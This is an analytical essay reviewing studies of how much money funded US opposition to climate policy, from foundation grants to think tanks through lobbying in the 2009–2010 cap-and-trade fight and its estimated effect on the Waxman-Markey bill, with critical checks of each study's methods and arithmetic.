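Brulle returned to the subject in 2021 with Galen Hall, Loredana Loy and Kennedy Schell-Smith in *Obstructing action*, a paper on the Climate Social Science Network's site. *Obstructing action* doubles the period studied to cover 2003 to 2018. It also corrects the two faults that had caused the most trouble, by leaving out trade associations and estimating how much of the money was spent on climate.

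The team gathered 508 candidate organisations from earlier academic lists, a list by the campaigning website DeSmog, and the American members of two conservative networks. They kept the 128 that were charities or advocacy groups and had opposed climate action. They then searched for grants in tax returns, a commercial database of foundations and the foundations' own websites, and found 49,354 from 3,787 foundations, worth $2.65 billion in total.

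The top 1% of grant makers, about 38 foundations, gave 67% of the money, and seven recipients received half of the total. The American Enterprise Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Hoover Institution received the most, as they had in Brulle's first study.

The 128 groups received $9.77 billion in total contributions. The grants cover a little over a quarter of that. The team could not identify the sources of the rest, which averaged 74% of each year's contributions in the paper.

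Only a small part of the anonymous money came through Donors Trust and Donors Capital. The two funds provided 13.7% of the identified grants, or about $360 million, which is less than 4% of all contributions. About twenty times as much came from unidentified donors, who did not need these funds to stay anonymous because the public copy of a charity's return omits donors' names.

The paper concedes that some of the unidentified money could have come from small donations, and that existing disclosure rules make it impossible to say how much. A think tank with 200,000 supporters who each give $50 would raise $10 million without disclosing any of their names. The team also checked whether groups that wrote more about climate depended more on unidentified money, and found no strong relationship. If donors had sought anonymity mainly because of climate, one would expect some relationship.

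To estimate the climate share, the researchers copied more than 615,000 documents from the groups' websites and sorted them with a topic model, a statistical program that groups words that tend to appear together. "Emissions", "warming" and "temperature" might form one cluster, and "teacher", "pupil" and "voucher" another. The program describes each document as a mixture of these clusters, and a researcher then decides what each cluster is about. The team built the model on a sample of 20,000 documents and applied it to the rest. They classed a document as climate work if topics related to climate or energy were the most prominent in it.

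Next they multiplied the share of such documents in each group's yearly output by the group's spending that year. If a think tank spent $10 million and 80 of its 1,000 documents were mainly about climate or energy, the method would assign $800,000 of its budget to climate. The team's estimate for all the groups combined averaged $36 million a year, while contributions averaged $616 million. Spending on climate peaked at $57 million in 2012 and then declined, while total contributions were about as high in 2018 as in 2012.

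The paper gives the climate share as "about 8%", but $36 million is 5.8% of $616 million, and 8% would be $49 million. Part of the difference may arise because the team multiplied the shares by spending and then compared the result with contributions. This is unlikely to explain all of it, since the groups would have had to spend only $450 million a year while receiving $616 million. The 8% may also be an average of the groups' percentages that ignores their size. For example, if one group spends $90 million with 4% on climate and another spends $10 million with 24%, the average of their percentages is 14%, but only 6% of their combined spending goes to climate. The main text does not show how the 8% was calculated, but for most purposes the difference between $36 million and $49 million matters little.

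The more important assumption is that the number of documents on a topic reflects the money spent on it. The method counts a blog post and a 200-page book equally, and it leaves out unpublished work such as a private dinner with senators. The category covers energy as well as climate, so it may include an article on petrol prices. The topic model also identifies a text's subject but not its position, so a paper supporting a carbon tax would add to the estimate of "climate obstruction". Some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it, and nobody knows their net size.

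Still, Capital Research Center asked around and counted experts, and its estimate of 5 or 6% is close to what the topic model implies. The agreement is partly luck, because the two estimates covered different organisations and defined climate work differently. But researchers with opposite sympathies both put the figure in the tens of millions of dollars a year, far below the $900 million.

Brulle's team, unlike the centre, left out trade associations, so its figure of $36 million is not the full cost of the opposition to climate policy. Trade associations bought the advertisements against Kyoto and employ many of industry's lobbyists.

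### Farrell's study of the groups' texts

The Yale sociologist Justin Farrell examined whether corporate funding correlated with what the groups wrote, in two papers published in late 2015 that used the same data. He added 46 organisations to Brulle's 118 and collected everything the 164 had published on climate change between 1993 and 2013. This came to 40,785 texts with more than 39 million words. According to the World Economic Forum (2015), they ranged from policy statements and published papers to blog articles. Farrell also recorded 4,556 people with ties to the groups, such as board members.

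Farrell counted a group as corporate-funded if it had received anything from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations in those years. According to DeSmog, 84 of the 164 groups had. Farrell told Bloomberg that he chose these donors as "reliable indicators" of a much larger corporate effort. Exxon's spokesman replied that in 2002 the company had committed $100 million to climate and energy research at Stanford. That does not conflict with Farrell's finding, because a large company can fund both the research and these groups.

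*Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement* (Farrell, 2015) links two organisations whenever they share a person, and measures how often each organisation lies on the shortest route between two others. If one man sits on the boards of A and B, a woman advises both B and C, and A and C have nobody in common, the shortest route between A and C runs through B, which raises B's score. Groups with Exxon or Koch money scored significantly higher than groups without it.

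The amount of money made no significant difference, however, and neither did a group's total assets. Farrell concludes that a corporate gift marks entry into an influential inner circle. But his result would look the same if groups received corporate money because they were already central. A company that wants to support free-market think tanks will hear of the well-connected ones first, and a central group will receive money from Exxon sooner than an obscure one. If money had made groups central, one would expect more money to have made them more central.

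He also compared the groups' texts with 14,943 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Times* and *USA Today*, and with what presidents and members of Congress had said about climate change. A program scored the similarity in vocabulary between each pair of texts from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Over the two decades, the groups' texts came to resemble news coverage and presidential statements more closely, but not speeches in Congress, where climate bills would pass or fail.

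Texts from groups with Exxon or Koch money resembled the news more than those from other groups, even after Farrell controlled for the groups' size, age, type and position in the network. The difference was between 2.7 and 3.8 points, depending on what he controlled for. He does not give the unit, but judging by the size of the numbers, the points are probably hundredths. The difference would then be about 0.03, on a scale where typical scores for the news were between 0.15 and 0.25. Advocacy groups scored about 8 points higher on the same measure than organisations that were neither advocacy groups nor think tanks, so an organisation's type counted for more than whether it had ever received money from Exxon or the Kochs.

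Similar vocabulary is weak evidence of influence. When a heatwave breaks a record, reporters and sceptics will both write about temperatures and records that week, regardless of funding. Farrell also removed very common words before the comparison, as is usual. Standard lists of these words include "not", so a sentence affirming the science and one denying it could look identical.

The second paper, *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (Farrell, 2015), examines content more directly. Farrell used a topic model to track themes in the groups' writing, and four themes distinguished groups with corporate funding from those without it. In the corporate-funded groups' writing, temperature trends, energy production, the benefits of carbon dioxide and natural long-term climate cycles all became more common, especially after 2007. In the other groups' writing, temperature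 trends became less common and the other three themes stayed level.

The abstract of *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* says that corporate funding "influences" what the groups write. In the text, as Philanthropy Daily quotes it, Farrell is more careful and says that his correlations "cannot untangle with certainty" the causes at work. His caution is right, because his measure records only whether a group was funded at any point in 21 years. A group that received one small cheque in 1998 counts the same as one that depended on Koch grants throughout.

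The dates also fit poorly with the idea that Exxon paid for these themes. The themes grew between 2007 and 2013, but according to the Drexel release, Exxon's traceable grants ended after 2007. So for most of the period when the funded groups were turning to cycles and the benefits of carbon dioxide, Exxon's foundation was no longer paying them, at least not visibly. The Koch foundations may have been, or Exxon may have given by other routes.

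### Who belongs on the list

All these results depend on which organisations are counted, which is a matter of judgement. The columnist in Philanthropy Daily complained that Farrell's 164 organisations included Canadian, British and Australian ones, business lobbies whose press releases are hardly comparable with a think tank's studies, and the International Republican Institute, which mainly passes on American government grants for promoting democracy. Since Farrell built on Brulle's list, any mistake in Brulle's list carries over into Farrell's, and the two studies' agreement about the shape of the movement is not fully independent evidence.

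Capital Research Center cited the American Enterprise Institute, which is harder to classify. Scholars there argued for a carbon tax in 2007, in the middle of Brulle's period, and the institute held meetings on the subject. A carbon tax restricts emissions, and organisations are supposed to be on the list because they oppose such restrictions. Including the institute hardly affects the $900 million figure, because its $264 million in revenue was under 4% of the eight-year total. But it received more foundation money than any other group, so whether it belongs on the list greatly affects any conclusion about what the foundations were paying for.

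Brulle's team partly answered this in 2021 by recoding the list and no longer counting a large think tank's whole budget as climate spending. But an organisation that publishes both for and against a carbon tax still won't fit a yes-or-no classification, however many rules the coders follow. A coder could cite the institute's 2007 publications to remove it from the list, or its other publications to include it.

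### How much came from fossil-fuel companies

Most of the money Brulle could identify came from conservative foundations with no oil company behind them, or from donor-advised funds. The Koch foundations gave 4.7% of the $558 million. Even on the generous assumption that the ExxonMobil Foundation kept up its 2003 share for all eight years, the two together would have given less than a tenth of the total. The literature review *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation* describes conservative think tanks as "funded by industry through affiliated foundations", which is the popular view, but Brulle's numbers don't support it as it stands.

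Even the Koch money is hard to classify. Farrell calls the foundations the philanthropic arm of Koch Industries and counts their gifts as corporate, while Brulle's team counts them with the conservative family foundations. Both descriptions are accurate, since the family owned a company that carbon limits would hurt and also held libertarian views that would have led it to oppose such limits anyway. Tax returns don't show which motive was behind the gifts. One small piece of evidence for political conviction is that the Heritage Foundation wanted to end subsidies for all sources of energy, according to its energy fellow Nicolas Loris. An oil company paying a think tank to promote its interests would probably not have asked for that position.

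Only about a quarter of the money has an identified source, and the rest may come from a different mix of donors. Companies that dislike publicity have good reason to give in ways that can't be traced. On the public record, fossil-fuel companies could have supplied anywhere from a few per cent to more than half of the think tanks' income, and there is not enough evidence for a more precise estimate. The low end seems more likely to me from the foundation data alone, but those data cover only donors that could not hide their giving.

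The industry's own money is easier to find in the trade associations, which the 2021 study left out. According to Capital Research Center, four associations of gas, coal and electricity companies took in a total of $240 million in 2010, more than three times what all the identified foundations gave to the countermovement in an average year. The associations spent only part of their income on climate, and gas producers had mixed feelings about limits on carbon, which would hurt coal more than gas. But companies that wanted to fight a climate bill could do so through their own associations, so they needed think tanks less than people commonly suppose.

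The donors, whoever they were, may simply have paid people who already agreed with them. Lindzen, for example, would have doubted the climate models without a grant. Kevin Laskowski of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, which monitors foundations, told Scientific American that conservative foundations tend to make large, general-purpose grants over many years, while liberal foundations pay for particular projects. A general-purpose grant does not commission a particular report, which makes it more plausible that the donors were supporting views the recipients already held.

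A sceptic with a salary, a press office and a conference budget will reach more people than one without, even if nobody tells him what to write. Some groups depended heavily on their main backer. Greenpeace counted twelve that got between 30 and 70% of their funding from Donors Trust in 2010. Without that money, their views would probably have stayed the same, but they would have published much less.

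Researchers have had little success in testing this directly. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* matched the ten best-connected donors in Brulle's network with the arguments that think tanks made, but gaps in the funding data left only 14 observations, far too few to separate the effect of money from the donors' choice of whom to fund. Exxon's withdrawal offers a better test. The company left for reasons of its own, and some groups lost a sponsor that similar groups had never had. If the groups that lost Exxon's money wrote as much as before and made similar arguments, its grants probably had little effect on their work.

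## Foundations and industry in the cap-and-trade fight, 2006 to 2010

Nine foundations that wanted limits on carbon emissions made climate and energy grants worth at least $368 million between 2008 and 2010, or about $123 million a year. Much of that money went to groups that wanted Congress to pass a national cap-and-trade law. The foundation grants that Brulle traced to the climate countermovement had averaged about $70 million a year, and they paid for think tanks' work on all subjects, including climate. A cap-and-trade bill passed the House of Representatives in June 2009 and died in the Senate the following summer. Researchers have argued since about which side had more to spend.

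### The plan and the grants

The Rockefeller, Pew and MacArthur foundations set up the Energy Foundation in 1991. It takes block grants from several donors and passes the money to groups that promote renewable energy and efficiency. This let groups apply to one office instead of five, and donors avoided paying twice for the same work. Nisbet (2018) recounts in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* that critics thought the arrangement gave too much power to a small staff who preferred business-friendly reform to grassroots organising. But he also cites a 2007 analysis of the grants by Delfin and Tang, which found that money went to local activists as well as national groups.

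In 2006 the Hewlett Foundation and several others hired the consulting firm California Environmental Associates to work out where climate grants would do the most good. The resulting plan, *Design to Win* (2007), had six sponsors, including Hewlett, the Packard Foundation and the Energy Foundation. The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet examined the plan and the grants that followed it in *Climate Shift* (2011). According to Nisbet, the consultants spoke to more than 150 experts and sorted the options by cost, location and the amount of carbon they would save. Their top priorities were a strong cap-and-trade system in the United States and Europe and a binding international agreement. They also asked American donors to raise their climate giving from $210 million in 2007 to more than $600 million a year. Only two sentences of the 50-page plan dealt with communication, the media and public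 opinion.

The sponsors created the ClimateWorks Foundation in 2008 to carry out the plan. The Hewlett Foundation committed $500 million to it, which Hewlett's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions* describes as the largest single grant in Hewlett's history. Less than that was available for a bill in Congress. Nisbet's records show $461 million of Hewlett's money as a five-year commitment, and ClimateWorks spent only $24 million on its programmes in 2009. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *foundations are losing the fight against climate change* reports that much of the money ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation have received since 2008 went overseas.

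Nisbet compiled records of 1,248 grants, worth $368 million, from nine foundations that had sponsored the plan or followed it. That total is probably too low, because several foundations had not yet published their 2010 grants. He sorted the grants by their descriptions, and those that mentioned a cap on American emissions or permit trading came to $39 million. Larger sums went to grants for promoting climate or clean energy policy that did not specify a particular policy, so the true amount behind cap and trade was probably a good deal higher. However, a grant could fall under several headings, so adding the totals for each heading would count some money twice.

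Half the money went to 25 organisations, 14 of which were prominent supporters of cap and trade. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, received the most, $34.7 million. The Natural Resources Defense Council received $14.1 million, and the Environmental Defense Fund, which had done most to promote cap and trade, received $7.5 million. These groups employed economists, lawyers and policy analysts who could draft a bill and defend it before a committee, while very little of the money went to organising ordinary voters.

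Nisbet correctly notes that the nine foundations gave more than ten times what the Koch foundations gave to groups that disputed climate science, but this compares nine donors with one family.

### An alliance with companies

Most of the environmental groups were charities, and the law limited how much they could spend supporting a bill. Nisbet puts the usual limit at $1 million a year for direct lobbying and $250,000 for urging the public to act on particular legislation. Companies have no such limit, so the environmental groups looked for companies that would lobby alongside them.

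Environmental groups and companies launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) in 2007. By 2009 it had six environmental groups and 26 companies, including General Electric, the coal-burning utility Duke Energy, Dow Chemical and PepsiCo. The members hired a mediation firm, the Meridian Institute, to run long negotiations between the environmental groups and the companies until they could agree on common proposals. USCAP then took a leading part in shaping the House and Senate bills.

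BP, DuPont, Shell, Ford and Chrysler all belonged, and all five had earlier been members of the Global Climate Coalition. A company that expects a law has good reason to help write it, especially if it hopes for free permits, so they may have joined without changing their minds about regulation. A utility that needs permits for 20 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, at $15 a ton, would pay $300 million a year at auction and nothing if the government gave it the permits.

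Companies outside USCAP also supported the bill, including Walmart and JP Morgan Chase. Nisbet counts six of the world's 15 largest listed companies as supporters of cap and trade in 2009. Supporters also had a separate publicity campaign, run by Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection, which announced in 2008 that it would spend $300 million over three years to recruit ten million advocates. It spent $34 million on advertising in 2009, about a third of the yearly rate it had promised, and had signed up 2.5 million people by the end of that year.

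### From the House to the Senate

USCAP had helped to shape the American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman-Markey after its Democratic sponsors, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. The bill would have cut emissions from the sources it covered to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below it by 2050. The government would have given away most of the emission permits in the early years, many of them to electricity companies. The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans voting for it and 44 Democrats against.

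Passing a bill was harder in the Senate, where a minority can block it unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Supporters formed Clean Energy Works, a coalition of 50 groups that included unions, churches and national security veterans. It hired the lead pollster from Barack Obama's 2008 campaign and put more than 200 organisers into states and congressional districts. In early 2010 the Environmental Defense Fund and Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation paid the Republican consultant Frank Luntz to find language that might appeal to conservatives.

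Their opponents bought advertising, lobbied and mobilised conservative voters. The American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, a coal industry association, spent $31 million on advertising in 2009. It had persuaded its members to give more by pointing to Gore's promised $300 million campaign, which never reached its planned size. About 160 companies and groups lobbied on the first Senate climate vote in 2003. By the end of 2009 the number had risen to 1,160, though many of them wanted to change the bill rather than defeat it.

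Voters were mobilised against cap and trade largely by advocacy groups such as Americans for Prosperity and FreedomWorks, which were already campaigning against Obama's health-care plan. The groups presented cap and trade as another tax and another example of big government, so opposing it cost them little extra. Nisbet estimates that conservative advocacy groups spent only about $5 million on climate and energy in 2009. Relying on journalist Jane Mayer and political scientist Theda Skocpol, he writes that Tea Party activists, conservative protesters who had organised that year, pressed several swing-state senators into withdrawing their support. An estimate of climate spending will miss most of a campaign like this, because the same rallies were used against both the health-care bill and the climate bill.

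Corporate support was also weakening. BP, ConocoPhillips, Caterpillar and the tractor maker Deere left USCAP in February 2010. Senators John Kerry and Joseph Lieberman produced a Senate version that spring, but Democratic leaders gave up on it in July without a vote. An unnamed Obama administration official complained that environmental groups had spent about $100 million and "weren't able to get a single Republican convert on the bill".

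### Brulle's count of the lobbying

Federal lobbying reports cover the whole period and offer a way to measure at least one part of the fight. In *The climate lobby*, Brulle (2018) took the reports for 2000 to 2016 from a database kept by the Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks political money. He searched for 12 terms, including "climate change", "cap and trade", "carbon", "renewable energy" and "fuel economy", in the descriptions of what lobbyists had worked on, and found 64,162 reports.

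Because the reports do not split spending by subject, he had to estimate the climate share. For each sector and year, he multiplied the sector's spending by the share of its reports that contained one of his terms. For example, if utilities spent $100 million in a year and 300 of their 1,000 reports mentioned climate, he would assign $30 million to climate.

The estimate for climate lobbying over the 17 years was more than $2 billion in 2016 dollars, or 3.9% of all federal lobbying. Before 2007, climate lobbying never exceeded $50 million a year. It reached $362 million in 2009, more than 9% of all lobbying that year, and fell steeply after 2010.

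This method can make the estimate too high or too low. A report counts in full even if it lists climate along with nine other subjects, which inflates the estimate. The search terms also pick up lobbying that may have nothing to do with cap and trade, such as a carmaker's on fuel economy rules or a solar company's for a tax credit. But the reports leave out advertising, public relations and voter organising, on which Brulle thinks lobbying clients spend about as much as they do on lobbying.

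The changes over time are more reliable than the totals, because the same faults affect every year. Companies evidently spent more when they thought a bill might pass. Climate lobbying rose from $93 million in 2005 and 2006 to $443 million in 2007 and 2008, and to $716 million in 2009 and 2010, when Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress. It dropped to $315 million in 2011 and 2012, after Republicans had taken the House. Members introduced 234 climate bills in 2013 and 2014, nearly as many as the 248 in 2009 and 2010, but lobbying fell again, to $229 million, because hardly any of those bills could become law.

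Electric utilities spent the most, $554 million, or 26% of the total. The fossil fuel sector spent $370 million and transport $252 million. Another $628 million came from 231 smaller industries, none of which accounted for more than 2%. Brulle dates these sums from 2006 in his text and from 2000 in a caption, but his percentages fit only the longer period. He found that the utilities, fossil fuel and transport sectors, together with large general business associations such as the Chamber of Commerce, outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about 10 to 1.

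### Companies on both sides

Brulle warns against reading the 10 to 1 ratio as opponents versus supporters. Companies within a sector often disagreed, and their reports do not show that disagreement.

The utilities are the best-studied case. Kim, Urpelainen and Yang (2016), cited by Brulle, found that in 2009 and 2010 utilities that generated much of their power from natural gas tended to lobby for the legislation, while those that relied on coal tended to lobby against it. Burning gas releases roughly half as much carbon dioxide as burning coal for the same electricity, so a price on carbon would have given gas-burning companies an advantage over coal-burning ones. The utilities' spending, the largest sum in Brulle's count, therefore includes money from both sides. Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch found that, across companies in general, the cleanest and the dirtiest both lobbied heavily while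 those in between spent little.

A modest amount of corporate support for the bill would greatly change the ratio of opposing to supporting money. If the business sectors spent $10 for every $1 from environmental groups and renewable energy companies, and 20% of the business money favoured the bill, opponents would have spent $8 and supporters $3. If 45% did, each side would have spent $5.50.

The political scientist Jacob Grumbach doubts that much of this support was sincere. He noted in 2015 that some companies belonged both to USCAP and to the coal coalition fighting the bill. In his view, they preferred no law at all and joined USCAP so that any law that passed would be acceptable to them. He adds that the companies associated with USCAP stopped lobbying for climate legislation as soon as it was no longer a threat. A company protecting itself against a bad law would be expected to do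 that, but a sincere supporter might also have stopped once a Republican House had made a bill hopeless. Membership of both coalitions is better evidence for Grumbach's view, because a sincere supporter had no obvious reason to keep paying dues to the coal lobby.

Even so, such a company was not wholly an opponent. While it bargained for free permits, it was also helping to assemble a bill that could pass. The same company might help the sponsors in May by endorsing a draft, then make their work harder in September by demanding more concessions. Lobbying totals by sector can't show which kind of lobbying the money paid for, and neither can totals by company without a record of what the lobbyists requested.

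### The dispute over *Climate Shift*

The same problem had already caused a public quarrel in April 2011, when Nisbet released *Climate Shift*. The Nathan Cummings Foundation had given him $100,000 for it. He announced in a press notice that environmentalists had "held spending edge over opponents", which contradicted what most people on the losing side believed. In the report itself he wrote, more cautiously, that the environmental movement appeared to have narrowed the gap.

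Brulle was one of the paid reviewers. According to Grist, he saw the finished report only in the week before its release, withdrew his name and returned the cheque. He said that Nisbet's own data contradicted the claim about spending. He then helped Grist publish a reanalysis, which Grist acknowledged had not been peer-reviewed. The reanalysis also used research from the Center for American Progress Action Fund, whose parent organisation had campaigned for the bill.

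The two sets of figures look like this, with supporters of the bill first and opponents second:

| Measure | Nisbet | Grist |
|---|---|---|
| Climate and energy work, 2009 | $394m against $259m | $64m against $173m to $220m, counting only money that could legally go into unlimited lobbying |
| Lobbying, 2009 | $229m against $272m, on all subjects | $22m against $175m |
| Advertising, 2009 | $48m against $167m | The same figures |
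| Donations to members of Congress | About 9 to 1 for supporters before the House vote | 8 or 9 to 1 for opponents in the 2010 election cycle |
| Independent expenditures, 2010 | $7m against $73m | The same figures |

Nisbet calculated the $394 million from tax returns and annual reports. Some environmental groups reported their climate spending. The Environmental Defense Fund, for instance, listed $33.4 million for "stabilizing climate". For groups that gave no figure, Nisbet assumed that a percentage of their spending went to climate. He used 10% of programme spending for the Nature Conservancy and seven other conservation organisations, which added $78 million. For the Sierra Club, he used 80% of what it spent on studying and influencing policy, which added about $31 million.

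He treated the opponents the same way. He counted 10% of the budgets of most think tanks, 80% for four that specialised in climate, and 100% for one energy institute, for a total of $36 million. About $3.5 million of this appears to be a mistake, since he counted the whole budget of the Independent Women's Forum when his rule called for a tenth. The advocacy groups added $5 million. Almost all the rest of the $259 million total came from six trade associations, including the Chamber of Commerce, which he counted at 25%, the American Petroleum Institute at 50%, and the coal coalition at 100%.

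Grist called nearly all the environmental figures "pure guesses", which is unfair to those taken straight from tax returns, but the guesses matter. The researcher Thomas Webler checked the World Wildlife Fund's tax return for Grist and found about $20 million for public education, after grants and projects for wildlife and habitats abroad. Nisbet had put the group's climate and energy spending at $22 million. The return may have covered a different year, since its totals don't match Nisbet's, but a wildlife charity is unlikely to have spent its entire education budget on climate. Nisbet's total also includes $10 million from Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, which did not support the bill.

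His result depends heavily on such choices. The American Petroleum Institute accounts for $97 million of the opponents' $259 million, a figure that assumes half its work concerned climate and energy. If the true share was 90%, the opponents' total rises to $337 million. If the conservation groups spent 5% on climate instead of 10%, and Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth are left out, the environmental total falls to about $346 million. Together, these changes would make the two sides nearly level, and none of them is far-fetched.

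Grist's main reply was that most of the environmental money could not legally pay for unlimited lobbying. Nisbet himself calculated that only 19% of it belonged to advocacy groups exempt from the lobbying limits on charities. Grist applied that share to $335 million, a lower total from the report's original summary, and got $64 million. The revised edition's total of $394 million would give $75 million. For the opponents, Grist used two percentages from Nisbet's report that measure different things. Trade associations accounted for two-thirds of the opponents' spending on all subjects, while trade associations and advocacy groups together accounted for 85% of their spending on climate and energy. The 85% figure is the right one here, and it gives $220 million.

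That means the opponents had about three times as much money that they were free to use for lobbying, whether or not they did. The comparison leaves out the charities' reports, public events and general advertising, which supporters relied on because the law allowed them. Both sides were trying to influence the same senators, and a campaign for a cap on emissions can do that without mentioning a bill by number.

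The disagreement over lobbying was mainly about how to count the companies' spending. Environmental groups spent $12.8 million on lobbying in 2009. Nisbet added $152.7 million from USCAP's corporate members and $64.1 million from other supporters, for a total of $229 million. He counted everything these companies had spent on lobbying, so the total included all of General Electric's $26.4 million, even any it spent lobbying on taxes or defence contracts. He said plainly that the sums showed each side's capacity for influence, not what it had spent on the bill. Brulle still called the assumption "extremely dubious". Without the companies, the opponents lead by $272 million to $12.8 million, or 21 to 1.

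Grist conceded that this correction is too generous to the opponents' critics because it removes irrelevant lobbying from only one side. More than half of the $272 million came from the Chamber of Commerce, which was also fighting the health-care bill and included advertising in its lobbying total. Grist therefore preferred a comparison by the Center for Responsive Politics, in which the oil and gas industry spent $175 million in 2009 and pro-environmental groups spent $22.4 million, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1.

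But the $175 million also covers lobbying on every subject, and it presumably includes the $44 million spent by BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips, which were members of USCAP that year. Without those three, the ratio falls to just under 6 to 1. The figure also leaves out the coal companies and the Chamber, and adding them would raise the ratio again. Using the figure this way means counting a whole industry as one side, which Brulle advised against in his study seven years later. Opponents very probably spent more on lobbying than environmental groups did, but none of these ratios shows how much more the bill's opponents spent than its supporters.

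The two sides did not dispute the advertising figures, in which opponents outspent the environmental groups by 3.5 to 1. The Chamber spent $71 million of the opponents' $167 million, but much of that $71 million went to ads on health care. Without the Chamber, the opponents still outspent the environmental groups by 2 to 1. This is the firmest of the comparisons, although the American Petroleum Institute's $57 million may also have covered other subjects.

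Nisbet and Grist reached opposite conclusions about which side donated more. Nisbet used data from the website MapLight, which showed House members receiving $35 million from interest groups that supported the bill and $4 million from groups that opposed it. The Center for American Progress Action Fund found that these data left out 15 of the 18 organisations that Nisbet had listed as prominent opponents. Koch Industries, ExxonMobil and Chevron alone had given $4.4 million in the 2010 election cycle. Adding that sum to the opponents' total would still leave supporters ahead by about 4 to 1, so the omissions that Grist named are not enough to reverse the ratio. Grist got the opposite result because it compared different groups over a different period, with polluting industries on one side and environmentalists and alternative energy companies on the other. A bank that favoured the bill counts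 toward Nisbet's total for supporters but not Grist's.

The widest undisputed gap was in independent expenditures for the 2010 elections. The Chamber and two conservative groups, American Crossroads and Crossroads GPS, spent $73 million, while three environmental groups spent $7.2 million. The conservative groups campaigned on the economy and health care as well as energy, and the comparison leaves out the unions and other allies of the Democrats. Most of this money came too late to affect the bill, which the Senate had abandoned more than three months before the November vote. Some senators may have expected the spending, since in January the Supreme Court had lifted the limits on such spending by companies and unions.

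## How much the opposition's money changed climate policy, 2010 to 2026

The Senate dropped the cap-and-trade bill in July 2010 without a vote, even though foundations had paid for the economists and lawyers behind it. The opposition could have caused this by lobbying on the bill, pressuring Republican senators, or spreading doubt about climate science. Companies paid for most of the lobbying, while advocacy groups and think tanks were more involved in the other two, so whose money mattered depends on which of these methods worked.

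### Working backwards from share prices

In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimate that the Waxman-Markey climate bill would have had a 55% chance of becoming law if companies had not lobbied on it, and that the lobbying cut this to 42%. They value the expected climate damage from that drop at $60 billion. According to Fernandez (2019), in *First-of-its-kind study quantifies the effects of political lobbying*, nobody had previously measured how lobbying changed a climate policy's chances.

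Lobbying reports show how much companies spent, but not whether they supported or opposed a bill. In *Political lobbying and climate policy*, Meng explains that he and Rode used two markets to work out which companies stood to gain or lose. One was a betting market on whether the United States would adopt cap and trade. If a contract pays $1 when the law passes and nothing otherwise, a price of 40 cents suggests that bettors put the chance at about 40%. The other was the stock market, where investors had to value each company without knowing whether the bill would pass.

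Suppose a utility would be worth $9 billion if the bill passed and $10 billion if it failed. At a 40% chance of passage, its shares should be worth 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 10, or $9.6 billion in total. At 50%, they should be worth $9.5 billion. An economist can't observe the $9 billion or the $10 billion, but can see that the shares lose $0.1 billion when the chance of passage in the betting market rises ten points. A rise from 0 to 100% would therefore cost the company $1 billion. A company whose shares rise with the chance of passage is expected to gain from the bill.

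The more a company stood to gain or lose, the more it spent. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the Chicago energy institute where Rode works, reports that expected winners outspent expected losers. General Electric, an expected winner, spent $53.7 million and the Californian utility PG&E $49.7 million, according to Contrary Magazine's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*. FedEx spent the most among the expected losers, at $35.8 million, ahead of Boeing at $27.7 million.

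Meng and Rode then fitted a game-theory model in which each company lobbies for its own benefit. This let them infer how effective companies think their lobbying is from how much they spend for a given stake. If two companies each have $100 million at risk and one keeps spending after the other stops, the one still spending presumably expects more from the next dollar. Meng and Rode concluded that losers lobbied more effectively than winners, by enough to outweigh the winners' larger budgets.

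The $60 billion is about 13% of the worldwide damage expected from the emissions the bill would have prevented. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) reports that damage as $467 billion, which gives about $61 billion. The calculation leaves out the cost of preventing the damage. An earlier paper, *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets* (Meng, 2014), estimated that the bill would have taken $150 billion off the value of listed American companies. By the same arithmetic, lobbying saved their shareholders about $20 billion.

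Even if the estimate is right, the bill would probably have failed without any lobbying. Of 100 such bills, 45 would have failed without lobbying and another 13 would have failed because of it. The chance that lobbying caused a particular failure is therefore 13 in 58, or about 22%.

### How firm the 13 points are

The inference from betting prices to winners and losers is fairly well supported. Few people traded on the betting market, so one large trader might have moved the price, but Meng tested for this in 2014 and found no strong reason to think it had distorted his results. He also checked whether investors understood the bill, which promised free permits to certain manufacturers whose energy use exceeded a threshold. Companies that qualified did better on the stock market than those just below the threshold. The bill would also have let American companies trade permits with Europe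 from 2012, which would have made European permits cheaper. When the betting price rose, European permit futures for 2012 fell, while 2011 futures responded differently.

Working out the effect of lobbying from there is harder. The calculation depends on losers lobbying more effectively than winners, yet in 2014 Meng found that an extra dollar of lobbying did about as much for either group. If that result is right, the winners' larger spending should, if anything, have helped the bill. Meng and Rode told Gabbatiss that losers may have been better at organising or gathering information, or may also have lobbied on related issues, but that they lacked the data to say which.

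Expected losses also don't show which way a company lobbied. Walmart, Duke Energy and Ford are among the expected losers, although Walmart had publicly backed the bill and the other two belonged to the alliance that helped write it. Chevron, which the bill's supporters counted as a prominent opponent, is among the expected winners. Meng and Rode have a reason to ignore public positions, since a company may endorse a bill it hopes will fail. But a company may also lobby sincerely for a bill that will cost it money, because it fears something worse from a regulator.

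The spending figures probably include lobbying on other subjects. According to emLab, Meng's research group in Santa Barbara, the study covers the 18 months from mid-2009. General Electric spent $26.4 million on all its lobbying in 2009, so it is unlikely to have spent $53.7 million on this bill alone in that period. The study also includes only listed companies, which did about 86% of the lobbying, and leaves out advocacy groups and private companies such as Koch Industries. Meng and Rode could not rule out the influence of other events, such as the BP oil spill of 2010. It is reasonable to believe that lobbying hurt the bill, but the figure of 13 points is much less certain than its precision suggests.

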